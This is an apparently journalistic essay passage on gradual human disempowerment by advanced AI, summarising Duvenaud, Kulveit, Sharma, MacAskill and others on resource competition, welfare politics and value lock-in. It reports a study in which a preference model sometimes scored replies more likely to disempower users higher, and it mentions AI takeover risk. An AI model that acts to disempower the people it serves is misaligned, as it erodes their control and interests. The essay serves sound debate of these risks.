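Duvenaud expects the early years to be comfortable, with cheap goods and excellent services. He thinks the danger comes later, when a growing machine economy runs short of something that people also need, such as land or energy. For example, suppose a household spends a tenth of its income on food and heating. If its income grew by 2 per cent a year and the price of these necessities by 5 per cent, they would take up its whole income after about 80 years. By then its income would be nearly five times as large as at the start, and for most of that time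 the family would have felt that it was getting richer.

Duvenaud imagines people condemning a family with an acre of land as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings. Inclusive morality, which has helped so many human outsiders, would then count against human beings. He admits that he can't conclusively explain why people couldn't keep a small share of resources for ever. But he puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, an estimate that seems to also include sudden takeovers by AI.

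Voters could demand a share of the profits while they still have power. This is probably the best protection available, and the survival of democracy in Norway suggests it can work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that it moves the problem from the economy to the state, because a government funded by AI profits doesn't need its citizens, even though they all rely on it for their income. In the franchise model, the vote depended on the threat of revolution, which automated security forces might end. Duvenaud adds that people who live on a fixed pool of benefits have a reason to silence one another, because any group's gain comes out of the others' share. He concedes that this is less true if they can persuade the government to enlarge the pool.

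AI also differs from oil and steam engines in that it learns from human writing, so it may carry human values even where people no longer make the decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that machine-made culture would be wholly alien. But human writing includes defences of slavery as well as attacks on it, and *Memetic Capture* points out that some languages and groups supply far more of the training data than others. Training can also favour the wrong things. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that had been trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless chatbot replies, and found that it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply that was more likely to disempower the user.

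AI might help people correct their values as well as copy them. It could search records for unnoticed abuses, or argue for animals and for people who can't speak for themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, persuasive AI could help small charities and campaigners compete with richer opponents. But audiences are poor at spotting false claims, so much would depend on whether the companies building these systems make them accurate.

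An AI that served present values too faithfully could also preserve present mistakes. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill warns that advanced AI could let whoever controls it lock in their values for a very long time. If British officials in 1750 had owned machines that taught approved opinions, tracked every runaway slave and never refused an order, no sailor could have hidden a fugitive, and no Quaker pamphlet would have reached a reader. Williams argues that we are probably committing some grave wrong of our own without knowing it. People could ask AI systems to stay open to correction, but somebody would have to decide whose corrections counted, and the victims of that wrong might have no say.
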